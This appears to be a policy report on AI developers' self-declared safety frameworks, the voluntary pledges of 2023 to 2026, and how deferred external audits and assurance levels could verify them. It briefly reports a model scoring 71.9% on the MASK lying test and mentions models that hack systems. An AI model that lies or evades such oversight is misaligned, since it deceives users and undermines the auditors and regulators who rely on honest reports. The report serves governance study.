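# Self-declared AI safety frameworks and the audits promised for later

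## What a self-declaration claims and what an audit adds

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states which severe risks it tracks in its most capable ("frontier") models, at what thresholds it will act, and which safeguards it will then have in place. The first appeared in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The frameworks most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that automate AI research.

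Developers mostly judge for themselves whether they have followed these policies. Some have promised or tried independent audits, and some laws schedule audits for later years. In the meantime, regulators, customers and everyone else exposed to the risk have to decide how far to trust the company's word. A *self-declaration* is a company's statement, unchecked by any outsider, that it meets a standard or follows its own policy. A *deferred audit* is an independent check, promised by someone or required by law, that is due after the company has made its declaration and people have begun to rely on it.

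### One threshold and its safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability. In the wording that METR reproduces, a model reaches this threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the novice could do with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI may not deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk, and it must have suitable security controls while it is still developing the model. A higher threshold, "Critical", calls for safeguards during development whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

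According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of OpenAI leaders reviews whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision. When its models neared the High threshold for biology in June 2025, OpenAI outlined stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI is therefore using the thresholds, but under the framework it decides for itself whether a model has crossed one and whether the response is sufficient.

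### Three claims in one sentence

When a developer announces that it has a framework and abides by it, a listener may take this to mean that the policy exists (existence), that the company follows it (compliance), or that a company following it is safe enough (adequacy). SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Those verbs cover existence and compliance but not adequacy, which depends on whether the thresholds are in the right place and whether the safeguards work.

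Each case requires different evidence. Anyone can confirm online that OpenAI has published its biology threshold. Checking whether OpenAI complied before a particular release requires seeing the test results, the date the company concluded that the model was High, and the safeguards running on launch day. Checking whether those safeguards are adequate requires trying to get dangerous help from the model and then judging how much remaining risk is tolerable. A developer could fully comply with a weak policy, or break a strict one without harming anyone.

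In practice, compliance is hard to separate from adequacy. OpenAI requires risk to be *sufficiently* minimized, so it can't claim compliance without also claiming that the remaining risk is acceptable, and its own leadership decides what counts as sufficient. The policies also change. METR found provisions for updating in all twelve frameworks. Its survey quotes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. A company's claim to follow its framework can therefore be tested only if it specifies a version and a date.

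Some frameworks grade protections in steps. The first version of Anthropic's policy grouped its required mitigations into "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research centre GovAI. An ASL is a *safety tier*, which describes how strong a company says its protections are. An *assurance tier* describes how thoroughly an outsider has checked a claim. One proposal would grade frontier AI audits into four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which are easy to confuse with ASLs. A company can announce a high ASL that no outsider has examined, and an audit at the highest assurance level could conclude with great confidence that a company's protections are weak.

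### Who checks, and how hard

Self-assessment has advantages, according to *Independent Evaluations* (2024) from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that collected public comments on AI accountability. Insiders have access to the relevant material, and internal evaluation was the more mature practice at the time. The agency still thought self-assessment was unlikely to be enough, since companies may excuse problems in their own work that an outsider would not. BSA, a software trade group, warned in its comments to the agency that firms forced to publish their internal assessments would run less thorough ones.

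In a *third-party audit*, an independent body with access to non-public information verifies a company's claims. A university group testing a public chatbot doesn't meet this definition because it sees only what any customer sees, and a company's internal audit team doesn't because it answers to the company's management, even if it sees everything. NTIA's list of audit questions includes whether processes, controls and performance are as the company claims (compliance) and whether the system has reduced risks far enough in the view of independent evaluators (adequacy). An outside assessment that checks only whether the developer has followed its own framework is a *compliance review*, and passing it doesn't show that the framework is adequate.

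Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that audits should cover the development process as well as the finished model. They compare AI with pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, where nobody can judge safety from the end product alone. An attacker who tampers with training data, for instance, may leave no visible trace in the model. They also worry about "safety washing", in which an audit improves a company's image and little else. One way to observe the process is through an *embedded assessor*, an outside evaluator who works inside the developer with some of the access its staff have. The contract affects what the public then learns, since it may give the developer a *redaction right*, the power to remove material from the assessor's published report.

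Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance by how thoroughly the assurer has checked a statement. In *limited assurance*, the assurer carries out restricted checks and concludes that nothing suggested the statement was materially wrong, meaning wrong by enough to matter to someone relying on it. In *reasonable assurance*, the assurer tests extensively and concludes that the statement is materially correct. Reasonable assurance rests on more evidence, though the two conclusions sound much alike to a layperson.

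### How far a declaration should move belief

The *credibility* of a declaration is how much it should change a reader's belief that the developer complies. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of developers comply with their frameworks. All of those developers declare that they comply, and so do 90% of the rest, because they lose almost nothing by declaring. Out of 100 developers, 60 declare truthfully and 36 falsely. Since 60 of the 96 that declare actually comply, a declaration should raise a reader's belief that a developer complies from 60% to 62.5%.

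Suppose instead that an auditor visits all 100 developers, and 95% of the compliant ones and 20% of the non-compliant ones pass. Then 57 compliant and 8 non-compliant developers pass, so about 88% of those that pass (57 of 65) are compliant.

What matters is the ratio between the rates at which compliant and non-compliant developers produce the evidence. For the declaration it is 100 to 90, for the audit 95 to 20. The audit even makes a mistake that the declaration doesn't, since it fails some developers who did everything right, and it is still far more informative. Changing the rates for non-compliant developers shows how sensitive both results are:

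| Evidence | Compliant developers who produce it | Non-compliant developers who produce it | Belief that the developer complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 60% |
| Declaration, when a false one costs nothing | 100% | 90% | 62.5% |
| Declaration, when most non-compliant developers dare not make it | 100% | 30% | 83% |
| Pass from a strict auditor | 95% | 20% | 88% |
| Pass from a lenient auditor | 95% | 80% | 64% |

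A lenient audit adds little to the company's own declaration, and field evidence from Gujarat suggests that leniency is a serious possibility when the audited firm picks and pays the auditor. But a declaration can be nearly as informative as a strict audit if non-compliant firms are afraid to make it. Silence can be informative too. In the original example, 4 in 100 developers make no declaration and none of them complies, so a reader should lower the estimated chance that a silent developer complies from 60% to zero. Two bodies of economic theory from the early 1980s address when statements and silence are informative.

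### Why talk can be cheap

Economists call a message "cheap talk" when the sender loses nothing by sending it and can send it whether or not it is true. Crawford and Sobel (1982) built the standard model in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects them both.

*Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT lecture slides, works through a simple model. The truth is a number θ between 0 and 1. The receiver wants her action a to equal θ, so her loss is (θ − a)². The sender wants the action to exceed θ by some bias b, so his loss is (θ + b − a)². In our case, θ can represent how safe an AI system is, and a how far the public trusts it. If the public believed every report, a developer whose system had safety θ would do best by reporting θ + b. The public would expect this, so exact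 reports would lose their meaning.

A coarser kind of honesty survives. Crawford and Sobel showed that in equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains the truth. Suppose θ is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, and the bias b is 0.1. Wolitzky's formula then allows at most two intervals, with the cut at 0.3. The public sets its trust at 0.15, the middle of the lower interval, when it hears "low", and at 0.65 when it hears "high". A developer exactly at the cut wants trust of 0.4 and misses by 0.25 either way, so it is indifferent between the two words. Developers below the cut prefer to admit "low", because "high" would produce more trust than even they want. Talk conveys less as the two sides' interests diverge. The cut moves down as b grows, and once b reaches 0.25 the declaration conveys nothing.

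The developer's situation may well be worse than this. Wolitzky notes that no message is informative if the sender wants the same answer whatever the truth and the receiver can only answer yes or no. A company that wants permission to deploy is close to that position. When no message is informative, the result is a *babbling equilibrium*, which *Signaling Games* (2007) defines as one where the sender's message doesn't depend on what he knows and the receiver's response doesn't depend on the message. The example in which 90% of non-compliant developers declare compliance is close to this.

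Wolitzky describes an exception, in which a seller has two goods and doesn't care which of them the buyer takes. The seller can credibly say which is better, and in the worked example this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same reasoning, a developer might be believable when it says that its cyber safeguards are weaker than its biological ones, as long as it gains nothing from ranking them that way. Its word alone would not be enough to support a claim that both are strong.

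Cheap talk can still be informative. The economists Farrell and Rabin suspect that most information is shared without costly signals. Corporate statements are also rarely pure cheap talk, since a company caught making a false one may face lawsuits or embarrassment. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and claims that the sender can withhold but not falsify at the other. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, studies cases near the cheap-talk end, where misreporting through some messages hurts the sender. A safety claim's place on the continuum depends on what the developer expects to lose by misreporting, which depends on whether anyone can find out.

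### When silence should count against a firm

At the far end of the continuum, where a seller can be vague but can't lie, buyers should treat silence as bad news. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller who knows how many apples, from 0 to 100, are in a closed box. If he says nothing, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". Buyers assume the worst that fits the statement, so the seller does best to tell them everything. This holds even for a monopolist who will never deal with these buyers again.

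Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved much the same result for what he called a persuasion game. A salesman has several pieces of data and may report or conceal each one, but may not misreport any. In equilibrium the buyer is extremely sceptical about anything missing, and the salesman discloses everything relevant. Milgrom gives a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator as another case.

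This argument mostly carries over to claims that a safety framework exists. Publishing a framework takes little effort and anyone can check that it is there, so people can infer that a frontier developer that hasn't published one doesn't have one. Similarly, if a developer could easily say it had passed an outside audit but doesn't, people can infer that it hasn't passed one. Several of the argument's conditions fail for claims that a developer follows its framework or that the framework is adequate.

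Grossman rules out lying by assuming that buyers can verify every statement afterwards at no cost. A seller would then back his statements with a warranty, and buyers would treat a claim without one as silence. His example of a claim that buyers can't verify is a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because nobody can say what "best" means. "Sufficiently minimized" has the same problem. Even a precise claim, such as that a model scored below some threshold on a given date, rests on records that outsiders can't see.

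Grossman's seller knows how many apples he has, but a developer may not know how dangerous its model is. METR lists the intention to test in a way that doesn't underestimate a model's full capabilities as a common element of frameworks, but found it in only seven of the twelve. A company that is silent about a risk may be hiding a bad result, or it may never have tested for that risk. Silence can also be innocent because publishing the details of a biological test or a security system could help an attacker, whereas disclosure costs Grossman's seller nothing.

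Readers may also not notice that something has been left out. Milgrom concedes that the buyer in his model can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", but the reader of a safety report usually can't tell how many tests the company ran. Milgrom suggests a model in which the amount of data is itself unverifiable, but doesn't pursue it. He does solve a case in which the buyer can absorb only k of the N facts available. The salesman then reports the k most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. It seems fair to read a long technical report with a favourable summary the same way.

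An apple buyer can punish a seller's vague claims by paying less. Many of the people who would suffer from a misused AI model buy nothing from its developer, so they cannot punish vague safety claims this way.

In Grossman's account, when nobody can verify quality, the seller can instead promise to pay if something observable goes wrong, as a carmaker does with a warranty against breakdown. A developer could likewise accept liability for harm, but this probably works badly for the catastrophic risks that frameworks address, because the losses could exceed what the company can pay. The remaining option is verification, which in most cases developers have so far only promised.

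### When a promised audit disciplines conduct today

Take a purely self-interested firm deciding whether to comply now, with an audit announced for later. Compliance costs it c. If it doesn't comply and an auditor catches it, it loses F. To be caught, it must be unlucky at every step: the audit has to take place (chance q), it has to cover the present period (chance r), and the auditor has to detect the breach (chance d). The expected loss from breaching is the product of all these, so the firm complies if

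q·r·d·F > c.

Suppose complying costs the firm c = 10, the penalty for a detected violation is F = 100, and an audit that covers the violation has a d = 0.5 chance of detecting it. If the audit is certain to happen and to cover the present, the expected loss from not complying is 1 × 1 × 0.5 × 100 = 50, so the firm complies. If the penalty and the auditor's skill stay the same, but the audit has only a 50% chance of happening and a 30% chance of reaching back to today if it does, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 7.5. That is less than the cost of complying, so the firm doesn't comply.

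The promise would have held with either weakness alone, since the expected loss is 25 with only q reduced and 15 with only r reduced, both still above 10. A promise can therefore fail through a combination of defects that each look tolerable. Either of two changes would make this one hold again. One is a penalty above about 133, and the other is the stricter auditor from the earlier example, who catches 80% of breaches and brings the expected loss to 12.

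The factor r is the easiest to overlook. It depends on the *look-back period*, the stretch of past conduct that an audit examines. If an auditor arrives in 2028 and examines only that year, r is zero for anything the firm does in 2026, however rigorous she is. The inequality also affects how much a reader should trust a declaration before any audit takes place. If it holds, more developers will be complying, and the reader can start from a figure above 60%. If it doesn't, the promise of an audit gives the reader no reason to trust the declaration more.

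The condition leaves out a good deal, including mistakes by firms and auditors. A firm that misreads its own test results isn't weighing c against F, so the threat of an audit won't correct the mistake, though the audit itself might. If auditors wrongly fail compliant firms with probability e, complying no longer fully protects a firm, and the condition tightens to q·r·(d − e)·F > c.

But a firm that depends on its reputation with customers, investors and recruits may lose far more than the formal penalty if a breach is exposed, even without an audit. Staff are the most likely source of exposure. They know what happened, so a firm that expects one of them to speak faces a risk even when q is zero. Wolitzky's slides on games with several informed senders show why a second informed source can matter so much. If the receiver can respond to any disagreement among the senders with an action they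 all dislike, there is an equilibrium in which they all tell the truth. Wolitzky warns that this assumption is not necessarily realistic. An employee who fears for her job may also stay quiet.

Delay weakens the incentive further. To a firm that discounts the future at 10% a year, a loss of 100 three years away counts as a loss of about 75 today, and the managers who made the decision may have left by then. A late audit can still lead to a penalty for a release that broke the rules, but the model will already have been in use for three years.

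## Voluntary pledges by AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Leading AI developers have made three joint pledges about safety: to the White House in July 2023, at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, and to the White House again on 29 September 2026. All three are voluntary and carry no penalty for breaking them. They differ mainly in what the companies promised to let outsiders do.

| Pledge | Promise about outside checking | Deadline | What followed |
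|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Tests before release, partly by independent experts | None beyond "before release" | Uneven disclosure, and no audit of whether companies kept the commitments |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | An explanation of what part outsiders play, "if at all" | A published framework by February 2025 | Twelve frameworks by December 2025, and none from at least six signatories |
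| White House Accord, 2026 | An outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the company's controls | None at signing | In December 2026, a target date for hiring the auditor |

### Outside testers in 2023, published frameworks in 2024

The first pledge grew out of a meeting in May 2023. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, the President and Vice President called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress their responsibility for safe innovation. In July, seven companies agreed to eight commitments, and by the following summer sixteen had signed. These included testing their systems before release with some help from independent experts, reporting publicly what the systems could and couldn't do, and protecting their models from theft. The commitments were meant to last until regulation covered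 much the same issues.

The independent experts tested models but did not audit the companies. A tester who spends a week trying to get weapons advice out of a chatbot learns something about that chatbot, but not whether the company protects its models from theft or has published everything it promised to. The commitments did not assign anyone else to check those things. They also let each company choose its testers and decide what those testers could see and say.

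Most frontier safety frameworks exist largely because of the Seoul pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each signatory promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. The companies promised much less about outside checking. They would explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing the risks and the company's adherence to its own framework, so a company could keep that promise by explaining that no outsider took part.

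*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve signatories that published a framework and names six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It was easy to see which companies had not published one, but the pledge set no consequences for failing to do so.

xAI met the deadline only in form. It published a draft in February 2025 and a fuller version in August, which was six months late by the reckoning of Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies. Gallagher describes the draft as mostly placeholders. It did contain some specific capability thresholds, though, and Stelling and colleagues report that the August version left them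 out. In July, between the two versions, xAI had released Grok 4, a model whose results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft.

### The Accord's four layers

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." President Trump, who called the agreement "morally binding", signed it with executives of six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both published frameworks after Seoul, are not among them.

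Each company committed itself to four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes from the signed text:

1. Internal controls, with which the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The text mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that hack into technical systems.
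2. An internal team that makes sure the controls are working and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal team and from the auditors and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

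In 2023, companies promised to let outsiders test models. They were now promising to go well beyond that by letting an outsider assess their safety controls and report to directors who don't run the business day to day. National Law Review points out that this arrangement is familiar from banks and other regulated businesses.

The words "operating as intended" limit what the outside assessor can conclude, because the company decides what is intended. If a developer builds a filter to block the hundred most common ways of asking for help with a pathogen, and it blocks all hundred, the filter is operating as intended, even if a patient attacker can find another way in an afternoon. The Accord therefore promises something close to a compliance review and leaves open whether the controls are adequate. The companies also promise to fix any issues found, but not to delay a release until they have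 fixed them.

### Who audits, against what, and when

The Accord omits almost everything that would determine the quality of the audit. According to National Law Review, it does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what counts as independence, how the auditor should test, what the auditor must report, or whether anyone outside the company will see the result. The government neither selects nor approves the auditors, and no federal agency supervises compliance. The Accord also sets no common testing method. The companies will instead meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so the firms under audit will have considerable influence over what the audit measures.

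Professional auditors were quick to object. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes an evaluator that accepts a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report, which customers could easily mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. If the evaluator had also helped design the controls, it would be assessing its own work. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, and reports that state what the assessor left out. A second auditor worries, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), that careless auditors will undercut careful ones.

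Both writers have something to gain. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, and a rule on qualifications could favour firms like hers over the small technical groups that know most about testing models. She accepts, though, that an assessment needs both kinds of expertise. The gap she describes is real regardless of who would fill it, because the Accord's wording would allow an auditor as lenient as the one in the earlier table, whose pass barely changes a reader's belief.

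The Accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it. These were added on 3 December 2026, after officials met the signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House said that the companies had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. Each company would also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance.

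The companies now have a deadline for hiring an auditor, but not for completing or publishing an audit. Oddly, the hiring deadline falls a month before the minimum standards that the auditor might be expected to check are due. An auditor hired that early could help make the standards testable, but she would then be assessing something she had helped design, which Desai warns about.

The incentive condition from the previous section, q·r·d·F > c, helps show how much the promise of this audit should discipline the companies beforehand. A hiring date raises q, the chance that an audit takes place. The Accord sets no look-back period, which leaves r unspecified, and d depends on an auditor whom the company picks. There is no formal penalty, so F consists only of embarrassment, and a company can avoid much of that because it need not publish the report. The promise of this audit is therefore not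 a good reason to trust the signatories' present conduct more, although the audit could still turn up something useful.

The government may add to this. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a June 2026 order that set up voluntary government scrutiny of frontier models before release. It also describes a new interagency "Super Intelligence Force", announced on 4 October, which has 120 days, until about the beginning of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. According to the Accord, it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. Some legislatures have already passed laws that require frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI have each promised embedded assessors separately from the Accord.

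### A questionnaire with no auditor

The G7 governments relied instead on structured self-reporting. In 2023, under what they called the Hiroshima Process, they agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a reporting framework based on the code in February 2025. Companies that take part fill in a long questionnaire on topics such as how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers online. About twenty organisations had answered by the end of April 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

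A fixed list of questions makes omissions easier to notice than in an ordinary safety report, because readers can see when a company leaves a standard question blank or answers it evasively. They can also compare two companies' answers to the same question.

The OECD collects and publishes the answers, but neither it nor anyone else verifies them, and companies that take part receive no certificate that they could later lose. One question is whether the company uses independent outside expertise to assess risks, and readers have only the company's word for that too. The answers are therefore still self-declarations, though better organised. It would be easier to hold a company responsible for a false answer than for a vague promise in a blog post, because the answer is specific and on the public record, but somebody with inside knowledge would first have to come forward.

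### What outsiders could measure

Researchers without access to the companies have graded them on what they make public. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the eight 2023 commitments into 30 indicators and searched the public material of all sixteen signatories for evidence on each. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%.

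The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run. The average score was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of protection, so some of those eleven may have had good security and preferred not to describe it.

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the frameworks that followed Seoul against 65 criteria, which they drew from established risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether the framework states the maximum risk the company will accept in each area, perhaps as a number of deaths for biological and chemical risks. Each company received between 0% (no mention) and 100% (exemplary) on each criterion, and wording such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will". One researcher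 scored three of the four dimensions and a second scored governance. Two more then reviewed all 780 scores, which the study lists with the reasoning behind each.

| Dimension | Median company | Best company | A company with every peer's best provision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
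| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The totals are low partly because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice, and Stelling and colleagues call them aspirational. The gap in the last column is harder to excuse, because a company could triple the median score by copying provisions that at least one competitor had already published. The gap is widest in governance, where any company could appoint a risk officer or set up an audit function immediately, without waiting for scientific problems to be solved.

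On internal audit, seven of the twelve companies scored zero. Microsoft scored highest at 50%, while G42 (an AI company based in Abu Dhabi) and Anthropic each scored 25% for committing to some form of independent review. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantive process for outsiders to verify their security measures, and each scored 25%. All twelve scored zero on committing to let external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Compared with these earlier commitments, the Accord's second and third layers are a considerable step for its signatories, at least on paper. The Accord's omission of publication also looks less like an oversight, since none of the twelve had offered evaluators that freedom before.

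The study also found that companies put off specifying their safeguards for the most dangerous levels of capability. Anthropic's May 2025 framework gave detailed security measures for its ASL-2 tier but only broad outcomes for ASL-3. OpenAI described in some detail the security it would need for models at its High threshold, but not at Critical. G42 defined safeguards for its first three levels and left the fourth undefined. Google DeepMind listed measures that it "may" use. Each company promised to have suitable protection by the time it was needed, but outsiders couldn't judge in advance whether it would be enough.

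Waiting to specify safeguards is defensible, because a company can't easily specify them for a capability that no model has yet. But the delay means the company decides on safeguards when it has a finished model and most wants to release it. It also leaves a later auditor little to test against, because almost any safeguard satisfies a promise to develop one.

The scores also have weaknesses. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third, a role disclosed in the study. The researchers used their own judgement to weight the criteria. Anthropic has also replaced the version of its framework that they graded.

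Rankings also depend on what the graders assess. Meta (21%) finished just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%) in this study, but AI Lab Watch, which grades a wider range of practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, also ranks Google DeepMind above Meta. Its expert panel awards letter grades based on dozens of indicators across six domains, covering much more than frameworks. In the December 2025 edition, the best grade was a C+, for Anthropic and OpenAI, and no company got above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people.

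### What a score can't show

All these exercises grade documents and disclosures, so a company can score low because its careful practices are poorly documented, or high because of a good framework that its staff ignore. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and say that nobody can tell these cases apart without independent auditing. They also score whether a process exists, not how good it is. A company could earn full marks for committing to an outside audit and then hire an incompetent auditor.

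Outsiders can occasionally catch a departure from a framework without special access, but only if the rule is precise and the result is public. Under the August 2025 version of xAI's framework, as Gallagher describes it, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said that the limit didn't apply to a model meant for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

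Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, the company updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on a public reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about risk evaluations, a spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later that Google had run additional tests that confirmed the update was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers from this that Deep Think had already been running on a new model, which may be right. Outsiders could see the jump in performance but not the tests, so they couldn't determine whether Google had followed its framework. An auditor with access to the test records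 probably could have done so in a day.

### Publishing early and revising

In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that companies were right to publish their frameworks, despite how vague and hard to check they are. He is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Karnofsky argues that nobody can yet measure the risk from a future AI system that might help someone build a biological weapon, because there is no such system to study and there are no past incidents to count. By contrast, the operator of a nuclear plant can put numbers on a limited set of accidents that would damage the reactor core, and a drug company can measure a drug's effects on patients. Rigorous answers about AI may have to wait until a dangerous system exists, and other industries took decades to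 mature. Some people conclude that AI development should wait for risk management to mature, and others that regulation should wait while development continues. Karnofsky thinks both groups underestimate how long the wait would be.

Karnofsky proposes that companies treat a safety policy like software, releasing a first version, seeing what goes wrong and improving it. Companies presented the early frameworks as provisional. Google DeepMind called its framework exploratory, and OpenAI labelled its own "Beta". On this view, lack of rigour is a weak criticism of a framework, because the realistic alternative in 2024 was no framework. Critics would do better to ask how often a company revises its framework, and whether it lists the open questions and eventually resolves them. Karnofsky acknowledged that the companies were already falling short by that test. They had spoken of adding independent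 oversight but had published few updates.

Manheim and colleagues had raised the opposing concern eight months earlier. They accept that internal auditing has advantages, but argue that it "can easily become safety-washing" when outsiders have no say in which concerns it must address. In their view, a business would be a laughing stock if it refused an outside audit of its accounts because it had done enough checking internally, or if it wrote its own accounting standards.

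Manheim and colleagues also argue that an audit nobody can fail does not serve its purpose. If an auditor finds a dangerous behaviour, the developer trains it away, and the final report describes only the repaired model, the public does not learn how the fault got that far or whether there are others like it. They would have the auditor report the failure even after the repair, much as a financial auditor reports a material misstatement that the company has since corrected. They would also expect a healthy company to have a record of faults it had caught itself, and would treat an empty record as a warning. They object to OpenAI's framework on these grounds, because the company can keep adding safeguards to a model that tests as too risky until it can argue that the model falls below the risk threshold.

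Manheim and colleagues agree with Karnofsky that fixed standards become outdated and that standards should keep changing. They point out that ChatGPT changed its underlying model and gained image features in under a year. But they would have an independent board that includes industry members revise the standards, whereas Karnofsky would let each company revise its own and have critics watch the pace.

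### What later events add

Early publication did have some of the benefits Karnofsky hoped for. Twelve companies had published frameworks within about a year and a half of Seoul, which gave legislators something to build on. California's law makes a company answerable for breaking its own published framework. The xAI case also supports his view, because nobody could have caught the company exceeding a limit it had never published. In the Accord, six companies promised the independent oversight that the first frameworks had only mentioned as an aspiration.

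Karnofsky wanted critics to watch how often companies changed their frameworks, but a revision can weaken a framework. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had become weaker or less specific without a clear justification, and xAI's missing thresholds are an example. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, readers can't tell whether a company has learned something or dropped an inconvenient rule. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't meet its own safety thresholds.

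Karnofsky, who had helped design Anthropic's original policy, later explained the change from inside the company. In the account Gallagher quotes, the old rules put Anthropic under heavy pressure to conclude that its models lacked the dangerous capabilities, because finding otherwise would have forced it to slow down while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky doesn't believe the company made any unreasonable calls under this pressure. Even so, his account describes the bias in the cheap-talk model in a developer with an unusually strong reputation for caution, since the company deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold also stood to lose if it had.

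His account supports the case for outside assessors, who would have less to lose by finding that a model was dangerous. It doesn't show that they would have preserved the pause commitment, because Anthropic dropped it openly, and auditors who can report violations of a policy have no power to stop a company from changing it. Hermle and Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors would not tolerate commitments that cut into returns.

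Gallagher goes further and warns that an auditor who checks a company against an undemanding policy will probably pass the company. Her remedy resembles the board Manheim and colleagues proposed. In American accounting, a specialist nonprofit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it, so no public company writes the rules for its own audit. She also reports the opposing view of policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks the technology is moving too fast for legislators to define the best standards and that technologists should lead. She agrees that legislators shouldn't write the technical detail. An independent standards body would meet much of his objection, but the Accord doesn't create one, and its signatories have pledged to write the standards together.

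## The four proposed AI Assurance Levels

The companies that signed the White House Accord promised an outside auditor or evaluator, but the accord doesn't specify how thorough the review must be. Eight months before the signing, Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors had proposed a way to specify this. Their AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, grade an audit by how much the auditor verifies independently and how much she takes on the company's word. At the lower two levels, she assumes the company isn't trying to deceive her and looks for mistakes and negligence, while at the upper two she also looks for deception.

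| Level | Length and rough cost | Access to systems | Access to the company | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, tested from outside | Organisation chart, written statements, some interviews | Achievable and already piloted |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months; $1 million or more | Partial view inside the main systems, samples of training and test logs | Safety documents, records of decisions, interviews across departments | Early to mid-2026 |
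| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full view inside all models, plus training data and detailed logs | Any process or decision, and internal messages about safety | Very difficult; possibly early 2027 with heavy investment |
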